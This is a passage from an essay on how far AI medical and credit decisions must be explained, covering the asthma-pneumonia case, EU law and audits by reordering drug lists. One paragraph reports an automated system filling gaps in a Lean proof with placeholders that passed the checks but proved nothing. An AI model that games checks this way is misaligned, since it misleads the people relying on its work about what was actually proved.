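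A well-known case shows what this approach can miss. In the 1990s, researchers including Rich Caruana trained several models to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could send low-risk patients home. One model, a set of readable rules, had learned that asthma lowered the risk. This was true in the records because hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where most recovered. Sending such patients home because the model rated them low-risk would have endangered them. A neural network trained on the same records was more accurate, but the researchers chose not to use it on patients because it had probably learned the same pattern and might have learned others that nobody could see.

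London could reply that predicting deaths under existing care is a different task from deciding whom to send home, and that a proper test of the second task would have exposed the error. This reply would be right, but some patients with asthma might have died in such a test. Any doctor could see from one readable rule that something was wrong before any patient went home. So an explanation can be useful even to someone who ultimately cares only about accuracy, because it suggests where to test.

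Aspirin is also a slightly misleading comparison. Doctors didn't know how it worked, but they knew what they were giving and could test that one drug for one purpose. An AI system's advice combines many patterns, perhaps a different set for each patient, and a trial of the whole system would show only how well those patterns work on average.

### Explanations that people can act on

Kate Vredenburgh's "The Right to Explanation" (2022) gives a reason for wanting explanations that doesn't depend on accuracy. She argues that people have an interest in informed self-advocacy. They need to know the rules institutions use to make decisions about them so they can plan how to act, and how those rules were applied so they can contest mistakes and hold someone responsible. A person who is refused a loan without being told why doesn't know whether to pay off a debt, correct an error in her file or complain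 of unfair treatment.

If a patient learns that an AI system ruled out drug A because she weighs 40 kilograms, she can point out that she weighs 80. Knowing only that the system is right 95 per cent of the time would not help her find that error. She can also object to a forbidden reason, such as her race, without any medical knowledge.

The legal scholars Lilian Edwards and Michael Veale argued in 2017 that people harmed by an algorithm usually want something done about it, and that outside audits might achieve more than a right to an explanation. A quick second opinion may well help a patient who has received the wrong drug more than a page of reasons would. But whoever gives that opinion will do it better if the reasons help the patient say what to recheck.

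Pamuk's *Beyond Transparency* raises a political objection to both transparency and counterfactual explanations, which tell people what would have had to be different for the decision to change. It argues that both leave people dependent on experts and officials despite promising to empower them, and it calls for explanations that help the public scrutinise the power behind such systems. Counterfactuals are open to this objection because there are usually several true ones. The hospital could tell the patient that she would have received drug A if her kidneys had been healthier, or if drug A had been first on the list. Both might be true, but only the second would embarrass the hospital, and the hospital decides which one she hears.

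Vredenburgh's argument still holds, since a patient with a selective explanation is better placed than one with none. But because the hospital chooses what to explain, someone other than the patient has to be able to check what it left out.

### Whether machines face a stricter standard

Doctors can't fully explain their own decisions either. Zerilli and colleagues (2019), in "Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making", argue that demanding to see inside an algorithm applies a double standard. A judge explains a sentence by citing facts, aims and principles, not her neurons, and other people accept that. Human decision-makers also have biases they don't notice. Zerilli and colleagues think that algorithms should give the kind of explanations we expect from people, and that a higher standard could deprive us of useful systems.

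Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, takes a similar view of language models. Someone who asks "why did you say that?" usually wants reasons that would make sense of the answer if they were true, not a list of activations. Choi argues that a model can supply such reasons and that people do the same thing, because people explaining themselves have no more access to their brain's mechanism than a model has to its activations. On this account, a justification is correct if it fits the structure of the subject matter.

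That standard is too weak for the doctor, because it requires only a sound explanation and she also needs a faithful one. But the comparison with people is fair, since the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study didn't explain their choices faithfully either.

There are still reasons to ask more of machines than of doctors. A doctor who tends to pick the first drug on a list affects her own patients, while a model with the same tendency may affect patients in hundreds of hospitals on the same day. Colleagues can often guess how a doctor went wrong because they trained as she did, but they have less idea how a network goes wrong. Networks are also much easier to test, because a developer can show a model the same patient a thousand times with the list in a different order, whereas a doctor would remember the earlier occasions. These differences justify more testing of machines, but not demanding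 a complete account of a machine's internals when a test would answer the question.

Another worry is about institutions rather than individual decisions. In *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026), an essay arguing for public funding of mathematics, Park warns that institutions are starting to delegate judgment to systems whose reasoning they can't fully examine. A system may be right so often that people can't do without it, and Park writes that "indispensability without intelligibility is a dangerous bargain". Automated water plants still employ engineers who understand water chemistry, because every complex system eventually fails in a way its designers didn't foresee. If the hospital's doctors followed the blood pattern for ten years without anyone studying it, and a new strain then made the pattern useless, there might be nobody left who could treat these infections well.

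Park wants AI systems to state the claims on which an important decision depends in a form that a computer can check, and wants public institutions to have their own access to the leading models. Neither measure would remove the need for knowledgeable readers, as Park's example shows. In May 2026, an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about distances between points. One team had an automated system write the disproof in the proof language Lean, and the system filled gaps with placeholders that passed the computer's checks but proved nothing. Another team completed a version, but only by assuming the two deepest results it needed. A reader who didn't know the relevant mathematics could have mistaken either version for a full proof.

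The essay gives a good reason to keep some people who understand the subject and can examine the system, but much less reason to think every doctor or patient must understand each recommendation.

### What European law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, already gives people a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in certain automated decisions about them (Article 15(1)(h)). For years, lawyers disagreed about whether this amounted to a right to an explanation.

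The EU Court of Justice largely settled the question in February 2025, in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22). A mobile phone company had refused someone a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer was entitled to a concise, intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn personal data into the result. It said that neither a complex formula, such as an algorithm, nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. It suggested explaining how far different personal data would have led to a different result. If the company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it has to give the information to a court or data protection authority, which decides how much the customer may see.

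The ruling therefore doesn't require the full reasons, and a complete but unreadable account fails as an explanation. It does require a kind of faithfulness, because the explanation must describe what the company actually did with the data. A plausible story about creditworthiness would not comply if the story played no part in the score. The ruling also addresses part of Pamuk's worry, since a judge or official can see material that the company withholds from the customer.

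American credit law takes a similar approach. A lender that refuses credit must give the specific principal reasons, and normally lists no more than four.

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a separate right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when an organisation bases a decision on certain high-risk AI systems and the decision significantly affects a person in a way that she considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights. The wording again requires a usable explanation rather than a complete one. Unlike the GDPR right, this one doesn't require the decision to be fully automated.

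Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that came into force that July, postponed the main duties to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk systems that Article 86 covers, according to the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" (2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties, so someone could argue that it already applies. But it covers only systems that the Act classes as high-risk, and people probably can't count on using it before December 2027.

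The patient in the hospital may not benefit from either right. The GDPR right concerns decisions based solely on automated processing, and here a doctor decides. It could still apply if the doctor followed the system almost automatically, because the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that a credit score can itself count as an automated decision when a lender relies on it heavily. Article 86 covers uses such as credit scoring, recruitment and the triage of emergency patients. Software that recommends a drug would normally come under the Act as a medical device, a category Article 86 doesn't cover. The patient would then have to rely on her country's informed consent rules, which govern what her doctor must tell her whether or not the doctor used AI.

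### What the patient, the doctor and the auditor can use

The patient can use a short explanation if it tells her what the system assumed about her and what would have changed its advice. Suppose the hospital tells her that she would have received drug A if her kidney filtration rate had been 40 or more. She may remember being badly dehydrated when the nurse took her blood, which can lower the result, and ask for another test. She can also say which side effects she would find hardest to live with. She needs to know that the advice relies on the blood pattern, whether anyone independent has tested that pattern, and whom to ask for a second opinion.

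More detail can help the doctor, but explanations often persuade people to accept wrong advice as well as right advice. She would benefit most from seeing which reasons affected the system's advice and which of them she can check. For example, her screen could link the kidney result to the original laboratory report and the claim about drug A to a reference book. It could also note beside the blood pattern that no published study supports it, and how often drug A has failed in the hospital's own patients with that pattern. The hospital could then test the screen on past cases in which the system was wrong, and keep it only if doctors reject more of the bad advice than they did before.

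An auditor has time and can look at many patients at once. She needs the stored inputs, the exact version of the model and permission to rerun it, but little readable prose. Suppose she reverses the order of the drug list in 1,000 past cases, and the recommendation changes in 70 of them. The original explanations in those cases may have cited the patient's kidneys, age or other drugs, and each may have seemed reasonable to the doctor who read it. None of those doctors could have discovered the problem from a single explanation.

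O'Neill says that accountability systems should both help managers improve performance and give less expert people evidence they can use. The auditor's result could do both. The supplier can try to remove the effect of the list's order, and doctors and patients can understand what it means that 7 in 100 recommendations depended on it. If the supplier refuses an auditor access, the hospital can still reverse the list, resubmit the old cases and count the changes itself.
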